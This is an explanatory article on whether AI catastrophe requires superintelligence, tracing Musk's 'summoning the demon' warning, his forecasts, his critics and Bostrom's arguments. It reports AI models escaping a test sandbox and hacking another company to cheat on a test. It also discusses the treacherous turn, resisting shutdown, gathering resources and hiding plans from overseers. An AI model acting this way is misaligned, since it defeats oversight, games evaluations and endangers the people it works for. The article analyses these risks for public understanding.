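# Does AI catastrophe require superintelligence? Musk's "summoning the demon" warning and the case against it

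## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human intelligence. People have argued publicly about whether it could cause a catastrophe since at least 2014, when the entrepreneur Elon Musk likened building it to "summoning the demon". Musk had in mind a machine far more capable than any human. Many people who worry about AI today have less capable systems in mind, and others think fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced.

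In the autumn of 2026, three people gave different views of the danger from AI. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher in AI safety, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, warned in an expert panel for the magazine WIRED that software that helps scientists plan experiments could also help criminals, by cutting the time and skill needed to develop a dangerous pathogen (Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* is a Romanian summary of the panel). The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the destruction of humanity by AI is a story imposed by the industry. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real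 problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that the technology has problems but denies that an apocalypse is one of them.

Irving and Guerra do not contradict each other. She could accept his 50%, and he could accept everything she says about pathogens.

### Three questions that people run together

A good deal of the quarrel comes from treating these as one question:

1. Will there be a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, and if so when?
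2. Would it be a danger unlike any other?
3. Can AI cause a catastrophe without it?

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned against building superintelligence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he claims that if humanity builds superintelligence with its current methods and understanding, things will go "catastrophically wrong". The claim gives no date, and it would be just as true or false if superintelligence were fifty years away. Critics like to mock people in Scher's camp for predicting that human-level AI is imminent. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, people in that camp reply that this prediction was never essential to their case. They are right as a matter of logic, because a missed forecast doesn't make the conditional claim false.

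Timing does determine how urgent the danger is, though, and people who warn the public usually mention it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year will matter greatly.

People who doubt that machines will take over can still consider AI dangerous. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown. But in a remark that TVW quotes, he called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and all the information they take in. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI might act on motives of its own, but argues that governments, criminals and other groups can do "terrible damage"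 with software that is not autonomous. The "p(doom)" in its title is slang for the probability that somebody gives to AI ending in disaster.

Surveys of AI researchers can give different impressions of how much they worry about extinction because the surveys ask different questions. Scher cites an AI Impacts poll in which the median view was, in his words, "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone if its makers keep going. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's account of that survey is headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and continues, "Our survey suggests not". The two results are compatible, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry more about fraud or unemployment,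 which are nearer and more likely. A percentage alone also doesn't show whether the respondent was picturing a superintelligence or a plague that somebody made with a less capable AI.

### Four positions

Most people who expect some AI catastrophe give one of four combinations of answers.

| Position | Is superintelligence near? | Would it be a danger unlike any other? | Can AI cause catastrophe without it? |
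|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near and is the danger | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but this comes second |
| Superintelligence would be the danger, but it is far off | No | Yes | Perhaps, but this comes second |
| The danger lies elsewhere | Uncertain, and it matters little | No, or not one to tackle first | Yes |
| Both kinds of danger are real | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, believes superintelligence is close and is the thing to fear. In September 2026, he put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

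It is harder to name someone who holds that superintelligence is the great danger but a distant one. The existential risk scholars whom Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled in 2008 came close. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) cites their estimate of a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. A 92-year horizon is not quite a forecast that superintelligence will arrive late, but it is much longer than Hubinger's ten years.

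John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that an intelligence can do harm only through the systems it is connected to, and that humans already have the deadliest of these, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In one of his hypothetical examples, superintelligence brings almost certain doom the moment it appears. But he thinks it should be a lower priority, because people with less capable software will be able to end civilisation sooner, and money and attention are limited. LeCun belongs in the same row of the table for quite different reasons, as does Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who told the WIRED panel that running nuclear systems with today's AI models could bring catastrophic failures.

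Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, takes both kinds of danger seriously. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce, with nominees from more than 30 countries. It covers biological weapons and cyberattacks by malicious people, as well as scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control. Underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for a cyberattack, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Bengio also told WIRED that he fears the concentration of power in a few companies and states and wants development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

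Sotos and Bengio could agree on nearly every fact about pandemics, but they disagree about whether worrying about superintelligence detracts from work on pandemics, as Sotos insists, or whether a society can attend to both. Ball is not in the table because all four positions assume a catastrophe that he does not expect.

### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. Sotos quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not meet this definition because it greatly exceeds humans in only one domain. A machine that could do any office job as well as a competent professional might be broad enough, but it would not greatly exceed human performance.

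*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, calls this definition "provocative but fuzzy" and points out that his own argument does not use all of it. A machine needs to excel only in the domains that bear on increasing intelligence to set off runaway growth in its own. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. A system could have all six and still be bad at writing comedy. If those six are enough to make a system dangerous, the danger requires less than the word "superintelligence" suggests, and Bostrom and his critics have less to disagree about.

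Others use a stricter definition of superintelligence, or none. Wang speaks of a machine "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Common Dreams complains that President Trump uses the term as another name for AI in general.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Their glossary has no entry for superintelligence. Under their definition, every superintelligence is also an AGI, but people mostly use the term AGI for a machine about as capable as humans.

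"Narrow AI" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues use it for a system designed for one task or a few similar ones, however well it performs them. Sotos uses it for software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He calls this "savant" software. His definition is the useful one here because the dispute is about what superhuman skill in a single field could do in the wrong hands.

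Today's chatbots fit none of these categories. Bengio and colleagues call them general-purpose AI because they can perform a wide variety of tasks, and describe their abilities as "jagged" because they are excellent at some hard tasks but poor at some easy ones. By late 2026 such systems could write software, find and exploit security holes, and work through long tasks with little supervision. TVW reports that some had broken out of their test environments and hacked real companies. A researcher at Anthropic also claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematics problem, with the help of the company's chatbot Claude, although nobody had yet verified it.

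An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, uses tools, adapts to what it encounters and may hand parts of the job to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. A system can meet this definition without being AGI or superintelligent.

Misalignment is the tendency of an AI to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend or value. Those people may be the developers, the users or society at large, who do not always want the same thing. Misalignment can arise in very simple systems. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched its training but was not the one its makers intended. An agent like this is a nuisance, but people disagree about how much worse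 misalignment gets as AI becomes more capable.

The loosest term is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues apply it to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. Experts disagree about how much ability would be enough. Superintelligence would surely be enough, but the definition doesn't require it.

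Other writers use "loss of control" much more broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the term technically covers both a chatbot that slips past one of its own safety rules and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). "Strict" loss of control is severe and lasting, while "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can still stop it. A "deviation" is low on both measures, so it is weak evidence about strict loss of control.

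*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. People might also give control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the case in which somebody deliberately releases a highly autonomous system.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The death toll alone does not distinguish them. A plague that killed half of humanity would be catastrophic if the survivors rebuilt, but it would be existential if people permanently lost any say over their own affairs, even if nobody died. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows that if people cannot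 regain control, the result may be the complete and irreversible marginalisation of humanity rather than its extinction.

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between catastrophe and extinction, because an argument that works for one may fail for the other. Sotos points out that smallpox brought down the Aztec civilisation and the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, with no intelligence behind either. This is good evidence that catastrophe does not require superintelligence, but weaker evidence about extinction, since both diseases left survivors. Those who fear a superintelligence most can answer that a disease does not seek out survivors, whereas a capable adversary with a reason to do so might. The classic argument for the danger is meant to show that a superintelligence would have such a reason.

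Sotos partly avoids the difficulty by defining "existential threat" to include the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. By collapse he means a profound loss of technological capacity, for example to a level where people could no longer signal to other stars. A return to technology from before radio would count, even if people built radios again a few generations later. Under the stricter definition, some of his existential risks would be classed as catastrophic instead, so his conclusion that concerns about superintelligence are "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous" would have more support for catastrophe than for extinction.

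The 5% from the 2008 poll was the probability of a billion deaths, which would leave most of humanity alive, while Irving's 50% is the probability that everyone dies. Because the two figures estimate different outcomes, they don't contradict each other, and the gap between them doesn't show that people have become ten times more pessimistic.

Khlaaf objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers call for rigorous evaluation. She has a point, because past pandemics, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks give us a basis for estimating their risks, and human extinction has no such history. But it could not have one, so demanding a track record amounts to deciding to exclude extinction from the assessment.

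People who agree about everything AI can do may still disagree about which risks matter most. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so someone who counts those generations may give a small chance of extinction priority over a much larger chance of a disaster that people could recover from. Someone who cares mainly about people now living, or who takes seriously only risks that have precedents, will rank the two the other way round.

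## Elon Musk's warnings from 2014 to 2026

### The answer at MIT

On 24 October 2014, Musk took questions at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was "even close to being ready for primetime", according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*.

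Musk answered only the middle question. He said people should be very careful with AI, and that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international, to stop people doing something very foolish. He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out".

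The next questioner asked whether this meant no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, referring to the computer that murders astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk replied that HAL would be easy, and that it was "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he was imagining. He was still so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the following questioner to repeat herself, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

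Musk was more tentative than the press coverage suggested. Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, but Musk had said only that he was leaning towards some oversight.

More importantly, he didn't say what the machine would be trying to do, how it would get the means to hurt anyone, or why its makers couldn't switch it off. He gave partial answers on other occasions. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reports that at a Vanity Fair event around the same time, he imagined a program whose job is to get rid of spam email and which works out that the best way is to get rid of humans. In a documentary by Werner Herzog, he imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war. *Mark Zuckerberg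 Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) says Musk told American state governors a similar story in 2017, when he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization".

Both stories are about misalignment. In each, the program pursues the goal it was given, without malice, but the two stories require different levels of ability. The spam filter would have to defeat all of humanity, and it is hard to see how anything short of a superintelligence could do that. The hedge fund's program only has to start a war, which people of ordinary intelligence have often done.

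### What the metaphor claims

A metaphor isn't an argument, but this one contains at least three claims, and they don't all need superintelligence.

One claim in Musk's "summoning the demon" metaphor is that people create the danger themselves. Unlike an asteroid, AI is something people could decide not to build. But the same is true of an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, so the claim applies to machines of any ability.

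The demon metaphor also implies that the summoner is overconfident. Musk made this more explicit a few weeks later, when he wrote that the leading AI companies believe they can "shape and control the digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet. He was writing about superintelligences, but people can also be overconfident about controlling much weaker machines. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, both well short of superintelligence, had hacked their way out of a "sandbox", a sealed-off testing environment, and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on an internal test.

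Musk's warning depends mostly on the claim that nobody can send the demon back, which he only implied with "doesn't work out". Superintelligence would be the simplest justification for this claim, because a machine that can outthink everybody can presumably also stop them from switching it off. But people might also be unable to stop a less intelligent program because they have copied it onto too many computers to delete it, have come to depend on it, or fear that their rivals will carry on if they stop. Musk's own reason for thinking AI unstoppable is now similar to the last of these. "But even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told The Economist in July 2026, because progress in AI and robots seemed inexorable. He was talking about the momentum of an industry, which would be just as hard to stop if its products never became superintelligent.

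HAL is an awkward example for Musk. The "puppy dog" kills most of its ship's crew, which it can do because they put it in charge of the doors and the air. A machine far less capable than the one Musk feared can be lethal to people who give it that much control. But HAL couldn't wipe out humanity from a spaceship near Jupiter, so the example supports the possibility of a small-scale catastrophe and is little help in judging the risk of extinction.

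The metaphor also suggests something that Musk's other examples don't need, which is that the machine is evil. His first critics concentrated on that.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

Musk's interest in the subject came partly from reading. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book, on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also suggested *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, a book arguing that such machines could threaten human existence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*

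Musk's first warning with a timeframe became public by accident. In November 2014, a comment under his name appeared on Edge.org, a discussion site for scientists and other intellectuals, below a conversation called "The Myth of AI". The comment gave "the five year timeframe" for the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening", and added "10 years at most". It disappeared within minutes. Some readers suspected a hoax, but Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written it and said he had meant to email it privately to the site's founder, John Brockman, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The copy in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* refers to progress in "artificial general intelligence", while most other surviving copies have only "artificial intelligence". In both versions, Musk says he is not referring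 to narrow AI.

It is unclear what would have fulfilled this forecast. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens by noting that "something seriously dangerous" could mean anything from the stock market's 2010 "flash crash" to a superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. One participant would have counted narrow AI that helped black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could ban them. Another objected that Musk meant software that gets out of control, and that a worse computer virus was "not the issue at hand". Musk's warning probably requires superintelligence under the second participant's reading, but hardly does under the first's.

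His later forecasts are easier to trace. Fortune (2024) reported one he made in April 2024 to the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) covers another, which he made at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He made more in a July 2026 interview with the Economist, partially transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). His latest warning, a post of 19 October 2026, is the subject of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026).

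| When | What Musk said | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | No date | Nothing to check | Live Science |
| November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | 2019, or 2024 at the latest | No recognised AI disaster by either date | Business Insider |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed: in January 2026 he still spoke of it as to come | Fortune |
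| April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans within five years | 2029 | Open | Fortune |
| January 2026 | AI "could be" smarter than any individual human this year | End of 2026 | Nearly due, with no agreed test | Firstpost |
| January 2026 | AI may be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years | Early 2031 | Open | Firstpost |
| July 2026 | AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years | 2031 | Open | *Elon Musk on AI* |
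| July 2026 | Humans unlikely to be in control in ten years | 2036 | Open | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| October 2026 | Many people will be "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences" | No date | Nothing to check yet | IBTimes UK |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's predicted date for AI surpassing all of humanity stayed about five years away. His date for AI surpassing any single human slipped by a year in less than two years. This is a poor record of predicting dates, but it doesn't mean AI stood still. "Smarter than any one human" is also a bad measure for systems whose abilities are so uneven.

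The July interview supports, at most, that Musk once estimated a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe and declined to repeat the figure, although the website that published the transcript says in its summary that he "maintained" it. In the transcript, the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, brings up the number as something he said earlier. Musk replies that there is still a risk and that "It's not zero". When she asks directly whether he still believes in 10 to 20%, he talks about the heat death of the universe.

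He was clearer about control. Asked whether humans would still be in charge in ten years, he thought it unlikely and compared people to chimpanzees, who could hardly be in charge of a species so much more intelligent. This argument does need superintelligence, since it depends entirely on how much more intelligent than people the machines are. In 2014, Musk described losing control as the way AI could end in disaster, but in 2026 he expects it to happen and still thinks the most likely result is "amazing abundance". He doesn't explain why a machine that nobody controls would provide it.

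The October post is about a different danger. In video games, to "one-shot" an opponent is to defeat them with a single attack, and Musk seems to have meant that a machine could win people over just as easily, possibly including him. He gave no example or evidence. Persuading people doesn't obviously require superintelligence, since human cult leaders do it, and researchers can measure how persuasive existing systems are.

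### What Musk did about it

Musk never answered the MIT question about whether he would enter the field, but he had already invested in it. He, the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg had together put $40 million into Vicarious, a company that wanted to build an artificial brain that thinks like a person. Musk told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". He had also joined the advisory board of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) a few months before the speech.

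In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, for research on making AI safe. At the end of that year, he co-founded OpenAI. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. That year he also founded xAI, which trains such systems and now belongs to SpaceX.

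An obvious charge against Musk is that he builds what he says may destroy us. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* makes a version of this charge, calling his decision to "look on the bright side" one that "conveniently serves his own interests". His companies are developing software to do office work and humanoid robots to do physical work, so they would benefit greatly from a future in which machines do almost everything.

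In the July interview, Musk replied that he kept out of AI for a long time and then created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly" on it. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, which Musk now considers the leader. All this sped AI up, which he said "wasn't really my intention". He concluded that AI would accelerate whatever he did, and that he could "be sad about it or join the club".

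This reply conflicts with what Musk has just said. It assumes that AI will arrive at the same speed whatever he does, so he may as well take part and try to steer, but he says that founding OpenAI made it arrive faster. He could still argue that no single person can slow AI down in 2026, now that there are so many laboratories, but that wouldn't excuse what he did in 2015.

Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports Musk saying that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he would like to be around to witness it even if it wasn't. Whether this is consistent with his 2014 warning has no bearing on whether the warning was right.

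Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, made a different complaint. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes him as finding it "always interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing us when a person had died in a self-driving car that Musk built. Calo's point is that a person who talks about demons can overlook the danger of the machine he is selling. The AI in that car had no general intelligence, and the death, though a tragedy, was not a catastrophe.

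Musk's views on regulation have changed more than his views on the danger. In 2014 he leaned towards government oversight. In July 2026 he wanted the leading companies, including Chinese laboratories, to hold a call every few weeks and give one another a week or two to examine each new model before its release. A government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a serious problem its rivals had found, because, he said, officials without deep technical understanding would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release. Several of the companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they don't share unreleased models, and xAI isn't a member.

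In September, at a conference in Los Angeles, he again proposed that competitors run their own tests on each other's models, so that companies would no longer evaluate themselves. He admitted that his rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

The plan does not depend on superintelligence, and it looks most useful for AI that falls short of it. Rival engineers with two weeks and a good set of tests might well find that a model helps people make weapons or attack computer networks. They would be much less likely to detect deception by a machine that was far cleverer than they were and had a reason to hide something. The plan also starts too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review before release could have prevented that only if it had come before the company's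 own testing.

### The first rebuttals

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a reply on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), eighteen days after the MIT speech. He didn't name Musk, but he complained about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

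Brooks mainly argued that people had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, let a machine tell whether a picture showed a cat, but gave it no goals and no idea of what a cat is. The Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most will of its own, and it couldn't distinguish a person from a chair. A machine would need to understand people before it could be evil to them, and it would need hands or other tools to get the better of them. More computing power wouldn't automatically supply any of this. Brooks pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, as birds do, and that this took new mathematics as well as faster computers. In a later essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015)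 added that "intelligence" is a suitcase word into which people pack many different meanings.

Brooks's argument works quite well against the demon warning, but it is weaker against the spam filter example. A program that removes people because they are in its way doesn't need to hate them, or even to have a concept of them, so a Roomba's ignorance of human beings would be no comfort if the Roomba were very powerful. Brooks's point about ability still holds, because the machine would have to outwit people, and in 2014 nothing was close to doing so. His insistence that the machine would need hands looks less secure now that software alone has broken into a company.

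Brooks also cited a report for MIRI in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts did no better than anybody else, and both groups tended to predict it 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks inferred that nobody knows when it will arrive. This is a fair objection to Musk's estimate of five to ten years, but it also applies to the estimate of "a few hundred years".

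Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, came up with the most famous line of the dispute and used it repeatedly. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he says that worrying about evil superintelligence today "is like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", when we haven't even landed there. He explained his reasoning more fully to an interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that overpopulation on Mars might one day be a pressing problem, with some people perhaps dying of pollution, but that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". Machines might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he didn't know how to work on something so distant.

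Ng's comparison therefore doesn't address the conditional claim. Ng argues that the danger is far away and that early work on it would be wasted, but even a distant danger could justify early work. Overpopulation also builds up slowly, in full view of people who can respond to it, while Musk's demon is frightening because there may be no second attempt after the first mistake. In comparing AI to overpopulation on Mars, Ng assumes that AI would go wrong gradually and visibly, which is what the two sides disagree about.

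Ng also argued that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", because translation programs had by then read far more text than any human could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. This evidence shows that machines learned less efficiently than people, but not how good an inefficient learner can become with enough data and computing power.

Ng was worried about the labour market. He wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" while machines were about to displace workers. Sotos also thinks superintelligence distracts from more pressing things, but he points to a nearer catastrophe, whereas Ng saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity at all. At a conference that Fortune (2016) covered, Ng had no objection to others setting up committees on the question, but he didn't want to sit on one.

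Mark Zuckerberg took questions on a live video in July 2017. A viewer mentioned that Musk's greatest fear for the future was AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* (2017). Zuckerberg said he was optimistic, didn't understand the "naysayers" with their "doomsday scenarios", and found them "pretty irresponsible". Two days later, Musk wrote that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

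Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg offered much argument in this exchange. SlashGear's *Billionaire AI Battle* (2017) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that people can use any technology for good or bad, and so "you need to be careful about how you build it". That is the closest he came to an argument in the quoted remarks, and Musk had asked for much the same at MIT. They differ over whether AI is an ordinary technology, whose harm depends on how people use it, or one that could do harm when nobody wants it to. Zuckerberg assumed the former, but his view still allows for catastrophe, since someone might use AI to cause one.

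### What a missed date can show

Musk's Edge deadline passed in November 2024. His conditional claim survives, but anyone who believed him should still revise some of their views. He had said that direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI laboratory in which he had invested, let him see how fast the field was moving. The missed deadline is evidence that this access didn't make him a good judge of dates, and a reason to discount his later dates of 2031 and 2036. Anyone who expected smaller disasters to come first, as machines became steadily more dangerous on the way to superintelligence, should also be less confident. People who think the danger begins only when a machine surpasses all its makers have learned almost nothing, because no such machine existed by 2024. Until one exists, a decade without disaster can neither refute their view nor support it.

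The sceptics' timelines should be checked in the same way. In 2014, one participant in the LessWrong discussion, who claimed a technical background in AI, was confident that nothing from DeepMind would "escape onto the internet" any time soon. He was right about DeepMind, and his prediction held for more than a decade. Then OpenAI's models did roughly that, about twenty months after the latest date in Musk's forecast. They weren't superintelligent and nobody died, so the incident doesn't vindicate Musk's forecast or show what a superintelligence would do. But sceptics can no longer cite the absence of any escape, which was a reasonable ground for calm in 2014.

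## The argument that superintelligence is a danger unlike any other

The book that Musk recommended in August 2014 supplies the argument that his own warning lacked. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asks how people could survive the arrival of a superintelligence, and finds one advantage on our side, which is that "we get to make the first move". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make the case more bluntly and for a wider public in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). The two books differ in emphasis, but the same argument runs through both:

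1. Machines can become far better than people at achieving goals.
2. How capable a machine is does not determine what its goals are.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to keep itself running, to keep its goal and to gather resources.
4. Training does not reliably give a machine the goals its makers intended.
5. A large enough lead would let one machine prevail over everybody else combined.
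6. So the first failure may also be the last.

### The paperclip machine

The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He devised it because people tend to picture a superintelligence as a particularly clever human mathematician, according to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*

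A paperclip-maximizing machine with roughly human ability would be harmless enough. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) suggests that it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them. If it became far more capable than people, perhaps by improving its own design, it would have many more options.

People often object that a superintelligent machine would not want something stupid. One reader commented beneath *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom's interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, that maximising paperclips is "not even a remotely intelligent goal". Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal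 is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom allows that a goal may be irrational in some richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at scheduling his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

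According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even without a fear of death, the paperclip machine has a reason to avoid being switched off or reprogrammed to make staples, since it expects either to result in fewer paperclips. In the interview, Bostrom says that it might eliminate people to prevent this, and that it might also want the atoms in their bodies.

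A modest goal isn't obviously safer. A machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using resources carried no penalty and the machine had no better use for them, it would have no reason to stop.

The paperclip example is a poor illustration of the premise about training, because the machine has exactly the goal that somebody gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that nobody can reliably give a machine a goal. The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 4* includes the question of why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting something else. Developers adjust a modern system's internal numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals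 into it. Several goals can produce the same good behaviour, as in the coin experiment.

Tests might not reveal the problem either. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a reprinted passage from *Superintelligence*, describes researchers testing an AI in a sandbox, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and it turns on them. A machine too weak to win has a reason to cooperate whatever its goal is, so its cooperation is weak evidence about the goal. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". This could happen even if the machine had not planned it from the start. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might please him in ordinary ways until it is clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. It would then have a reason to conceal the idea until nobody could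 stop it.

Nobody could stop a superintelligence once it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all others combined. The makers of the paperclip machine would then discover their mistake too late to do anything about it.

### Why its defenders call the danger unique

A superintelligence with the wrong goal would foresee how people were going to try to stop it and would prepare for that. A virus can get past a vaccine by mutating, but it doesn't know that anyone is working on one, and a bomb has no plans. In the interview, Bostrom asks whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck, which we would presumably learn to guard.

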